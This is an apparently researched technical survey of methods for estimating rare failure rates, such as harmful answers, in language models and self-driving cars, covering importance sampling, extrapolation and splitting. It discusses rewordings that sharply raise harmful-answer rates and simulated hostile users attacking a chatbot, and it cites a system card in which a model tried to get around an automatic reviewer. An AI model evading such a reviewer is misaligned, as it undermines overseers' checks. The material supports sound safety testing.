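False flags by the judge could explain part of the increase, as in other tests with many tries. They were probably rare for Olmo-3-7B, because a judge that wrongly flagged even one answer in 10,000 would have flagged at least one answer to about 63% of the requests.

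### Sampling from a steered copy

Angell and colleagues adjust the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, which yields harmful answers with less compute. A stronger adjustment produces more harmful answers but also moves the adjusted model further from the original, which makes the importance weights less even. Two other settings keep the proposal distribution close to the original model's.

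One setting mixes the two models' probabilities at every token. If half of each probability comes from the original model, no token can contribute a factor above 2. But these factors multiply, so the limit reaches 2¹⁰⁰ after 100 tokens and offers little protection for long answers.

The other setting deals with length more directly. The steered copy writes only the opening of the answer and the original model writes the rest, so every later token contributes a factor of exactly 1. This should work well when the opening largely determines whether the answer will be harmful.

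The researchers choose the settings by the cross-entropy method, a standard way to tune a proposal. They draw trial answers under many random combinations of settings and keep the harmful ones. They then pick the combination with the highest value of

average of w × ln q over the harmful trial answers,

where w is the answer's weight relative to the trial distribution and q is its probability under the candidate proposal. The winner is the candidate closest to the ideal proposal, as measured by the divergence D that Chatterjee and Diaconis linked to the required sample size. The tuning used a tenth of the requests, and a single proposal then served for all of them.

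With 1,000 samples per request, most importance sampling estimates agreed with those from naive sampling with 10,000. Angell and colleagues report an overall saving of 10- to 20-fold, with 500 samples enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also tested sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts), using 20 leading but harmless questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

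The comparison can't confirm much below one in 10,000, because that is the smallest nonzero rate measurable with 10,000 samples. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The researchers also left out requests with no harmful answers in the ordinary sample, which distorts the comparison for the rarest failures. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 samples. If it does, its estimated probability is at least one in 10,000, which is at least ten times the true value.

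### The effect of rewording

Because the estimates took less compute, it became practical to study how wording affects risk. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

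The lowest of these estimates are not reliable. One is five in a trillion, which no ordinary sample could confirm, and it may be that low only because the proposal distribution missed the usual forms of failure. But the effect of wording also showed up in ordinary samples. On 100 requests, with 100 samples each, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the originals and to 61% of their worst rewordings. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

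Some rewordings also softened the request. One original asked for help disputing a card payment to "trick" a shop into a refund, and the rewording dropped "trick" and asked how to proceed legally. A model might reasonably answer the second version more often. Still, a developer who tests one phrasing of a dangerous request learns little about how the model will respond to other phrasings.

Angell and colleagues used the same rewordings as data for their forecast of unseen queries. Almost every request had versions in both the evaluation set and the deployment set, so a split by request would have been a fairer test of how well the forecast handles new requests.

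The forecast also used the raw distribution of the evaluation set's estimates rather than an extreme value curve. That distribution contains nothing above the highest estimate, so the forecast gives zero chance that any deployment query will be riskier than the riskiest test query, however large the deployment is.

### A test by other researchers

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested the steering method while developing a competing one. They estimated the chance of harmful answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, in five runs of 1,024 samples each. The average estimate was 31% too low for disinformation, 44% too low for hate and harassment, and 129% too high for illegal goods.

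Naive sampling would probably have done better. The true rates were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, and the average of five naive samples of that size would typically be off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. Harmful answers made up 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of the proposal's output, so in two of the three categories it produced them less often than the original model did. The result is therefore stronger evidence of how hard it can be to find a good proposal on a small budget than of how well a well-tuned one can perform.

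Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer decides, after sampling, to count milder outputs as failures too. They used a small story-writing model and a classifier that scores toxicity. With the original threshold, the steering method's average estimate was within 3% of the reference rate of 4.4 in 100,000. When they reused the same samples with three successively lower thresholds, the estimates were 20%, 36% and 58% too low. The proposal was tuned to produce the most toxic stories, so it rarely produced the milder ones that now counted as failures. A developer who broadens the definition of failure should therefore retune the proposal and draw new samples.

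### Training a copy to produce the event

Tuning a steered copy requires some examples of the failure, and for very rare failures these may be hard to get. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by training the proposal on a signal that changes gradually. They start from a formula that splits the error of importance sampling into two parts:

(relative error)² = [(1 − r) + χ²]/(rn),

where n is the number of samples and r is the share of the proposal's outputs that show the event. The term χ² measures how far the proportions of the event's different forms depart from those in the original model, and it is zero when they match. A good proposal needs a high r and a low χ².

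Training therefore tries to raise r by increasing a score that measures how close each output is to showing the event. If the event is that a certain word appears, the score is the log-probability that the model gives the word, averaged over all steps. This score is informative even when the word never appears. Training also tries to limit χ² by penalizing changes from the original model's next-token probabilities, and it strengthens the penalty when the observed weights become too uneven.

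A poorly chosen score can miss some forms of the event, like the coded leaks in the password example, and the penalty can't recover them. Yang and colleagues consider a score that also favors some harmless outputs much less of a problem than one that misses real failures, because the extra outputs only waste samples.

### How to check a probability of one in a billion

Measuring a probability of one in a billion to within 10% by counting would take about 100 billion outputs. Yang and colleagues therefore chose events whose probabilities they could calculate in another way. Most of their 319 test cases ask whether a given token appears in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. Its probability equals

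average of Σ p(target token | text so far),

where the sum covers the steps before the target first appears and the average is over ordinary outputs. If the model gives the target a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at each of 50 steps, the sum is 5 × 10⁻⁹, even though the target never appeared. A million ordinary outputs gave reference values with a standard error of about 1% for the rarest tokens.

This calculation is precise and needs no importance sampling, so a developer who cared about a single token would use it. No comparable formula exists for an event such as "the answer is harmful". The tests show that a trained proposal can find and weight very rare outputs, but not that it can do so when the failure is hard to define.

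The researchers measured accuracy by the 95th percentile of the log error over repeated estimates. A value of 1 means 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. They avoided the more common mean squared error because it hardly penalizes severe underestimates, and a single huge overestimate can dominate it. The squared relative error is 1 for an estimate of zero and 9,801 for an estimate 100 times the true value.

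The table gives the average number of samples needed to reach a value of 1 on GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters. The tokens had probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million.

| Output length | Trained proposal | Naive sampling | Saving in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million | 1,750-fold |
| 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million | 1,660-fold |
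| 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million | 949-fold |

For outputs of 50 tokens, this means about 37 minutes on one processor instead of 25 days. The saving stayed above 800-fold under stricter accuracy requirements, the strictest being that 95% of estimates fall within a factor of about three. With only 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates for tokens rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of 15. A version that trained an adjustment to the activations instead of changing the weights lost more of its advantage as the accuracy requirement tightened.

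More complicated events were harder to estimate. When the output had to contain three given words in order, the rarest case had a probability of about one in 800,000 and the saving was 35-fold. When the words could come in any order, the rarest case had a probability of about one in 270,000 and the saving was 11-fold, probably because the proposal had to cover every possible order. For a fairly common combination, with a probability of 0.26%, training took so long that the whole procedure took about 60 times as long as naive sampling.

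The largest model in these tests, Gemma-2, had 2.6 billion parameters and wrote only ten tokens at a time. It needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 Small for tokens of similar rarity. Yang and colleagues attribute the small scale to the computation needed to check hundreds of events many times. They did not run the steering method on their events because it requires examples of the behavior, so their results don't show which method would do better on the same failure.

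### Reading a rare rate from a common one

Developers often train a model further to make a failure rarer. When this works, the failure becomes harder to measure. Reichherzer and colleagues mention OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model tried to get around an automatic reviewer in 0.0% of samples, and they point out that "zero is not a rate." Their method, ALE, uses the model from both before and after the extra training.

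The main example is a model trained to write comparisons of secret codes that take the same time whatever the codes are. It fails when it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information. Two thousand outputs usually contain no failure, and it took several hundred thousand to count failures precisely enough to show that training had helped.

ALE works in three steps:

1. **Amplify.** Training changed the model's next-token probabilities. ALE reverses this change and continues in the same direction, past the earlier model, which should make the failure more common. Let t measure the position along this path, with −1 for the trained model and 0 for the earlier one.
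2. **Locate.** As t increases, the failure rate first rises roughly exponentially and then levels off as it approaches 100%. ALE looks for the last stretch before it levels off. It does this without a judge, by measuring how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the earlier model, which follows a similar curve.
3. **Estimate.** ALE draws about 1,000 outputs at the chosen position t₀, has the judge label them, and extends a straight line through the logarithm of the failure rate back to the target model.

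Extending the line requires its slope, which would normally mean measuring the rate at several positions. ALE gets it from one. The failure rate P is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so

slope s of ln P = average slope of ln(output probability) over the failures.

The models' token probabilities give the slope for each failing output. The estimate at any position t is then

P(t) = P(t₀) × e^(−s(t₀ − t)).

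In the example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at t₀ = 4.5, a rate of 12%. If the slope were 1.6, the estimated rate for the trained model at t = −1 would be 12% × e^(−8.8), or about 1.8 in 100,000. Small errors in the slope matter over this distance, since a slope 10% steeper would lower the estimate by a factor of 2.4.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts for versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, and 37 were within a factor of three. The method, ALE, improves on an earlier one by Pernice and Aranguri, which fits the line to measurements at several positions between a model and a less safe variant. With the same number of judged outputs, the earlier method had a typical error of a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.35 for ALE.

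Pernice and Aranguri found that their method needed up to 30 times fewer outputs than naive sampling and also beat importance sampling. But they scored each method on how well it separated requests that the model sometimes answers from those it never answered in 100,000 tries. This score measures ranking rather than the accuracy of the probabilities. Their version of importance sampling also drew directly from the less safe variant, without the mixing and tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

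### When the line can be trusted

The straight line is only an empirical pattern, and it held best when Reichherzer and colleagues measured well before the failure rate leveled off. When they moved the measuring position one unit further along the path, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three. ALE now gives no estimate if more than half of the judged outputs fail. The researchers added this rule after seeing a case where the line would have given estimates 11 and 71 times too high for the two models, so that case isn't an independent test of the rule.

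As a cross-check, ALE also reweights the same outputs by importance sampling. Some of the results for complete functions show that the two estimates can fail for different reasons. In the table, an estimate of 1 is perfect, and coverage is the share of the target model's failing programs that also appeared among the amplified failures.

| Direct failure rate | Coverage | Line estimate ÷ direct rate | Reweighted estimate ÷ direct rate |
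|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.019% | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |

Reweighting worked well when coverage was high but was off by up to a factor of 77 when it was low. The line did better at low coverage, but some of that may be luck. The rates of 0.010% and 0.008% come from two stages of training on the same task, and the line was nearly right at one stage and too low by a factor of eight at the other. Each direct count also contained fewer than ten failures, all of them programs that loaded a file safely but did not catch one kind of error. They failed the security test without showing the insecure behavior it was meant to detect.

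A reader's comment on the post by Pernice and Aranguri explains how the line can give the wrong rate. Suppose a model calls users "numbskull" once in a million answers and "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the less safe variant uses only "numbskull". Moving toward the variant makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon". The line then gives an estimate of one in a million, but the true rate of insults is 11 times higher. Coverage would reveal the error, but calculating it requires the large sample of rare failures that testers are trying to avoid collecting.

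### What outsiders can measure

All of these methods need more than the text of a model's answers. Steering the model and training a copy of it both require access to its weights. ALE doesn't need the weights, but it does need the full next-token probabilities of two versions of the model, including the one before the extra training. A company could give an auditor these probabilities without sharing the weights. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might also need only the next-token probabilities and the ability to start the model's answer with chosen text.

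Someone who can only send prompts and read the replies can't calculate the importance weights, so they can only count or extrapolate. Measuring a probability of one in 10,000 to within 10% by counting takes about a million answers to a single query. The results on rewording suggest that an outsider looking for failures should spread the samples over many phrasings instead of repeating one. Outsiders can run all three methods on openly available models, as the researchers did, but the probabilities apply only to the models tested.

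## Can a rare failure be reached step by step?

The splitting method estimates a rare failure rate by breaking the path to the failure into stages that are each fairly common. It requires a score that rises as a run gets closer to failing. The tester runs the system many times, keeps the runs with the highest scores, restarts from them, and repeats this until some runs fail. Kahn and Harris described the idea in a 1951 paper on how particles pass through matter. Engineers who calculate the reliability of structures use a version called subset simulation, which Au and Beck published in 2001.

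### Six steps of one in ten

Let s be the score of a run, and suppose the run fails if s reaches the highest of several levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K. A run that reaches one level has also reached every lower level, so

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

The tester starts with 1,000 ordinary runs and sets L₁ at the score that the top 100 reach, which makes the first factor 0.1. The tester then copies these 100 runs to bring the population back to 1,000, and adds fresh randomness so that the copies don't stay identical. If a run unfolds over time, as a text does, each copy can continue with new random choices. If it is a fixed input such as an image, the tester makes many small random changes to each copy and rejects any change that takes the score below L₁. The score that the top tenth of the new population reaches becomes L₂, and the process repeats.

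A failure with a probability of one in a million takes six such levels. Estimating a probability of 0.1 from 1,000 independent runs gives a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. Over six levels the squared errors add up, so the relative error of the product is about

√(6 × 0.009) ≈ 23%.

The tester gets this accuracy from 6,000 runs, whereas naive sampling would need more than 18 million. For a probability of one in a billion, nine levels and 9,000 runs give an error of about 28%. Naive sampling would need about 12 billion runs to match that.

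These figures assume that the runs at each level are independent. In practice, many runs descend from the same few survivors, which increases the error, and changing the copies enough to remove the resemblance takes extra runs. The spacing of the levels also matters because, according to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026), too few levels lead to extinction, where most runs never reach the target, and too many waste computing time.

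### Failures that arrive without warning

If the score records only whether the failure has happened, almost every run scores zero, so there is no top tenth to keep and splitting has no advantage over naive sampling.

A score that rises before some failures but not others is more misleading. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million. In half of the cases the score rises gradually, and in the other half the failing inputs are isolated, surrounded only by low-scoring inputs. A tester who starts with 1,000 inputs has a one-in-2,000 chance of including an isolated failure, and small changes to the surviving inputs will not lead to one later. Nearly every test therefore gives an estimate of about one in two million, half the true value. In the rare test that starts with an isolated failure, copies of it soon replace the other inputs, and the estimate jumps to about one in 1,000.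 The estimates are right on average, but almost every one is too low, as with the coded leaks that importance sampling missed.

Yang and colleagues point out that many language model failures are naturally yes-or-no events, such as whether an agent made a combination of tool calls that deleted important data. The ideal score for a half-finished output would be the chance that it ends in failure. But before the model has written anything, that chance is the same probability the tester is trying to find. Calculating it exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of just ten tokens. Testers therefore have to use a substitute score, and the published methods differ mainly in which one they use.

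### Splitting on image classifiers

Image classifiers already have a good score. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) estimated the share of small random changes to an image that would make a classifier mislabel it. Their score was the margin by which the strongest wrong label beat the original one. It is negative while the classifier is right and reaches zero at the point of error, so it shows how close each changed image came to being mislabeled.

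The method was first tested on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of the network could be violated and the rest could not. Splitting found violations of all 172, while 10 billion naive samples missed the eight rarest. Splitting typically took about 3 seconds per property, compared with 3 minutes for naive sampling. The two methods' probability estimates agreed closely wherever violations were common enough for naive sampling to measure. For the other eight properties, anyone can check that the inputs cause violations, but the estimated probabilities have not been independently confirmed.

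Each sample took much more computation than in the ideal example. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 samples per level and tried 1,000 random changes to each, or 10 million evaluations of the network per level. Larger color images needed more changes than small pictures of digits for similar accuracy. Some failures may be impossible, in which case the method would keep setting higher levels forever. The researchers therefore added a rule that stops the method and reports zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

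The estimates also showed that a classifier trained to withstand changes of size 0.1 became more robust to changes of size 0.2 as well, but its robustness to changes of size 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds of training.

### From pixels to prompts

Text is harder to change gradually because replacing one word can alter the meaning of a whole sentence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* avoids this problem by applying splitting to a model's activations instead of its input. It uses Wu and Hilton's benchmark, in which a random input makes a small model output a particular token. The score is that token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token.

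When the evaluation penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than the three earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as the best of them on the two-layer model. When the evaluation penalized underestimates heavily, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. Splitting depends on a distribution fitted to the activations, and it may reach activations that no real text would produce.

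Eshra and colleagues apply subset simulation to whole prompts. They represent each prompt as 200 random numbers, which a fixed procedure converts into 40 tokens from a small model's vocabulary. Small changes to the numbers tend to change only part of the prompt. They score each reply by its length or repetitiveness, so the method works on commercial models whose users can see only the replies.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, and then the target of 20,000. With 3,700 prompts, the estimated probability of reaching the target was about one in 3,000. Naive sampling with the same number of prompts would find about one answer that reached it. In four comparisons on other settings or models, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from naive sampling.

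These probabilities apply to artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say they are not estimates of how common the behavior is in deployment. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Ties can also bias the results, for example when many answers have the same length.

### Rewriting a story toward the extreme

The methods described so far vary the input. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and look for rare outputs, using Markov chains that physicists developed to study rare changes in molecules. Each step of the chain cuts a finished text at a random point, generates a new ending with the model, and accepts or rejects the new text based on its score.

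They have no fixed levels. In the long run, the chain produces each text x with a probability proportional to

p(x) × e^(bφ(x)),

where p(x) is its original probability, φ(x) is its score and b sets the strength of the bias. The researchers increase the bias in ten steps and then reweight all the samples to recover the original probabilities. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains the relationship between the two approaches: splitting uses a hard cutoff where methods like this use a smooth preference.

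The test model was TinyStories-8M, which writes simple children's stories. The researchers used two scores: the log-probability of the story, and a readability index that uses word and sentence length to estimate the age needed to understand a text. For each score, they generated about 400 million tokens with the chains and a similar number by naive sampling. The chains gave estimates for stories orders of magnitude rarer than any that naive sampling could measure.

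Many of the hardest stories to read were nonsense. In one, a character's name began "Trurururu" and repeated the syllable more than 50 times. Each added syllable makes the word longer and raises the index, so the chain can easily reach higher scores by adding more. A tester looking for difficult but meaningful prose would need a different score.

Nobody has independently checked the rarest of these estimates. Doubling the chain length changed some of them by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues think they are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

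Yang and colleagues later tested the approach on events with verified probabilities, and it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the local edits, which do not easily reach isolated forms of an event. Yang and colleagues developed a competing method, Iterative Unalignment, but their result fits a limitation in Dorman and colleagues' earlier work, which says that when a property is absent from nearly all outputs, the tester needs a substitute score that varies smoothly and correlates well with the property.

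### Moving the budget to promising beginnings

Splitting also suits text, because the model writes it from beginning to end. In Liu and colleagues' Weighted Ensemble method, the model starts many answers to the same prompt and pauses at regular checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the method sorts the unfinished answers into groups and gives each group about the same number of continuations, however many answers it contained.

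Suppose 100 unfinished stories each carry a weight of 0.01, and two of them look likely to turn toxic. The method replaces these two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, so each copy weighs 0.0004. It also reduces the other 98 stories to 50, which share the remaining 0.98. If five of the copies and none of the other stories end up toxic, the estimated probability of a toxic story is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

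Every word still comes from the original model, and each group keeps its total weight, so the estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups. Poorly chosen groups only make it noisier. Liu and colleagues tested this method on a story model with 33 million parameters, using a prompt that led to a toxic story about 12.4 times in a million.

| How the method formed the groups | Average estimate, per million | Samples needed, compared with naive sampling |
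|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.4 | 5.6 times as many |
| By toxicity so far | 18.6 | 2.6 times as many |
| By hidden states, then by toxicity | 12.9 | about half as many |

The toxicity score did badly on its own because the opening of a story rarely contains anything toxic, even if the story later becomes toxic. The model's hidden states (its activations as it writes) can show signs of toxicity earlier. The best version therefore started by grouping stories with similar hidden states, then switched to the toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint.

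The close agreement in the last row is partly luck. The reference value comes from about a million naive samples, which at this rate contain only 13 toxic stories, so it is uncertain by about 28%. Estimates from single runs of the best version also had a standard deviation of about one and a half times their average.

On harmful requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average splitting estimate over five runs was 14% too low for disinformation, 16% too low for hate and harassment, and 26% too high for illegal goods. These errors were much smaller than the steering method's in the same test, but naive sampling would typically have been even more accurate in the first two categories. Splitting can offer little advantage when failures are this common.

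Weighted Ensemble helped most clearly when the researchers broadened the definition of a toxic story after sampling, a change that had made the steering method's estimates far too low. The versions that used hidden states gave estimates within 3% of the reference values. The method had kept sampling milder stories in proportion to their weight, so it could count them later. Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals, so an outside tester would have to group the answers by score alone or by another model's representation of the text.

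### Learning the score from examples

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn the score for subset simulation from labeled failures and successes. They convert each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and score the case by how close its embedding lies to those of known failures.

The first test of SCARCE used pictures of handwritten digits with random changes. Testing a million changed versions of each picture gave a true error rate of 0.40% on average. SCARCE also gave 0.40%, while standard subset simulation with settings from an earlier study gave 0.96%. Failures this common can be measured without a rare-event method, but the comparison shows that a poorly designed sequence of levels can more than double an estimate.

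The second application estimates how often a chatbot breaks its safety policy when a share η of its users are hostile. Wang and colleagues assume that harmless users contribute almost nothing, so at turn t of a conversation

P(violation) ≈ η × P(violation at turn t | hostile user).

If one user in 1,000 is hostile and 10% of hostile conversations produce a violation at that turn, the overall rate is one in 10,000. An automated attacker simulated the hostile users in conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama-Guard-3-8B was the judge, and its hidden states provided the embeddings.

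A high score doesn't always mean a violation, so the researchers corrected for the mismatch with labeled data:

P(violation) = P(high score) × precision/recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that score high. If 0.02% of cases score high, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, the corrected violation rate is 0.02% × 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.016%.

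With the best score the researchers tried, the error averaged 2.6% across five turns and values of η from 0.001 to 0.1. But the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the result shows agreement with the reference data more than accuracy to within 2.6%. A score that had worked well on the digits had an error of 57%. When the researchers switched attack styles, the error rose to about 42% until they remeasured precision and recall on new labeled examples.

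The test is also easier than the low overall rates make it look. Hostile conversations produced violations 5% to 25% of the time, often enough for naive sampling to measure the rate directly. The overall rate is low only because the researchers multiply by η, which they choose rather than estimate. The results therefore don't show whether a learned score can find a violation that is rare even among hostile users.

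SCARCE has a mathematical guarantee against greatly overestimating the probability of failure, which is less dangerous than underestimating it. If the estimate at each level is not too high on average, then with 95% confidence the final estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. The guarantee does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true probability.

### Where the score comes from

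| Method | Source of the score | Is the estimate unbiased? | Source of the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | Margin between labels | Yes, if the changed copies are perfect samples and the score has no ties | 10 billion naive samples |
| Eshra and colleagues | Length or repetition of the answer | Not when scores tie | Naive sampling in four settings |
| Dorman and colleagues | Readability or log-probability | Only in the limit of long chains | 4.2 million naive samples, none in the far tail |
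| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Hidden states, then a judge's score | Yes, for any grouping | About a million naive samples for stories, 10,000 for harmful requests |
| SCARCE (Wang and colleagues) | Closeness to known failures | No, only overestimates are limited | A million changed versions per digit; measured attack success times η |

The methods reached the rarest events when the score was part of the failure's definition, such as a label margin, an answer's length or a readability index. Such a score has to rise before the failure can occur. Harmful answers and destructive actions have no built-in score like this. Even an unbiased method like Weighted Ensemble can return zero in most runs if its groups carry no useful information.

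Yang and colleagues note that learning the score from the model's own failures leads back to the original problem, because ordinary outputs contain so few of them. *Foresight* (2026) reports the same difficulty in simulations of a small molecule, where a method that learned from its own successes had too few to learn anything. The solution was to start simulations in the rare state, let the molecule relax back to normal, and reverse the recordings. This works because the physics is reversible, but a language model generates text only forward. Driving is an easier case, because the gap between two vehicles usually narrows before they collide.

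## What has rare-event estimation shown in driving?

Engineers have tried extreme value theory, importance sampling and splitting on automated driving. Robotaxis now carry passengers without a driver, so the estimates can be compared with a large number of real crashes. In simulation, importance sampling has cut the number of tests needed to measure a crash rate by a factor of about 2,000. Forecasts from near misses have roughly matched crash records for some kinds of collision, but they depend heavily on how the forecaster measures a near miss.

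### Counting miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

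That is the easiest version of the test because it assumes a perfect record. The table gives the distances for harder versions and for injuries as well as deaths.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
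| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, objects that the calculation uses only a car's mileage, although nobody would build a car without other reasons to trust it. Its author prefers to ask how much the driving adds to that earlier confidence, but agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove.

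Google's self-driving test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This almost equals RAND's figure for deaths, but Waymo accumulated those miles only by putting the cars into service.

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's published percentages imply that its cars were in about 183 crashes that injured someone, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the numbers are about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. The sample is larger than the 161 million miles in the table, and the reduction is far larger than 20%.

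Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a significant result on deaths alone, and it doesn't report deaths separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars were equally dangerous, they would have a 5% chance of causing none and a 21% chance of causing at most one. A single fatal crash could therefore determine whether the record counts as evidence of an improvement.

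The comparison also covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, and it pools many versions of the software. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars travel only on roads Waymo has already mapped.

### Making crashes common in simulation

In a simulator, a tester can change the traffic around a car until crashes become common. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues simulated a self-driving car and five other vehicles on two kilometers of a California highway. They trained neural networks to imitate drivers in recorded highway traffic, which gave them a probability distribution over ordinary driving. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision (the distance to another vehicle divided by the closing speed) fell below a threshold.

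The researchers tuned their proposal with the cross-entropy method, which Angell and colleagues later used on language models. The proposal could change the other vehicles' starting positions, speeds and directions, and 404 numbers that determined how their drivers behaved. After tuning, the other vehicles tended to box in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as naive sampling. The table gives the estimated number of events per million runs, with standard errors, for a car that relied mainly on lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance.

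| Time to collision below | Naive sampling, 1.3 million runs | Naive sampling, 100,000 runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 |
| 0.15 seconds | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 seconds | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

Importance sampling was clearly more precise for the two rarer events but no better for the most common one. The comparison also excludes the runs used for tuning, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs each. If the researchers had used all 600,000 runs for naive sampling, the standard error for the rarest event would have been about 4.5, half that of importance sampling. The tuning would be worthwhile only for events rarer than these or if the tester could reuse the proposal distribution.

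Three of the four importance sampling estimates were also lower than those from the largest naive sample, in one case by 2.5 standard errors. In a second test, on a car that steered by camera, all four were lower than the naive estimates, and one was less than half the naive value. These low estimates could be due to chance, since the four thresholds share the same runs. They could also occur because the proposal distribution misses some kinds of dangerous event.

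In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced the amount of simulation needed by much more, by changing much less of the traffic. In their simulations, the surrounding cars behave like recorded human drivers nearly all the time. At each moment, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening car makes a hostile maneuver, such as cutting in. The other cars keep their natural probabilities, so they contribute factors of 1 to the importance weight. Angell and colleagues gained the same advantage by having their steered copy write only the opening of an answer.

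Most moments on the road involve no danger, and a network trained on all of them has trouble finding the few that matter. The researchers therefore discarded the safe moments before training. In a preliminary task, where the goal was to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned the task from the remaining 0.7% but made no progress when trained on all the data.

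The next table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Naive sampling | Trained traffic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 meters | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometers | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
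| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

On the two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in natural traffic and once in 312 in the trained traffic. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,400 tests would have been enough. The method needed 91,000, roughly ten times as many, because the weights were uneven.

The researchers checked this estimate against 234 million naive tests, which would contain about 37 crashes at that rate. The two rates agreed within the precision that so few crashes allow. In the track experiments, a real car drove on an empty track and reacted to virtual traffic that a computer fed to it. Those results have no similar check, because nobody can drive a real car through 25 million tests. The number of tests leaves out the simulations used for training, but simulations are much easier to run than track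 tests. The trained traffic also worked on a second driving system without retraining, where it was about 1,000 times faster than naive sampling.

One version of the training collected its data from the traffic it was currently learning to produce. Its crash rate rose steadily during training, but its estimate of the natural crash rate was too low. The successful version kept its data-gathering behavior fixed, so its crash rate never rose during training. A tester who judged proposals by how many crashes they caused would therefore have picked the version that underestimated the natural rate.

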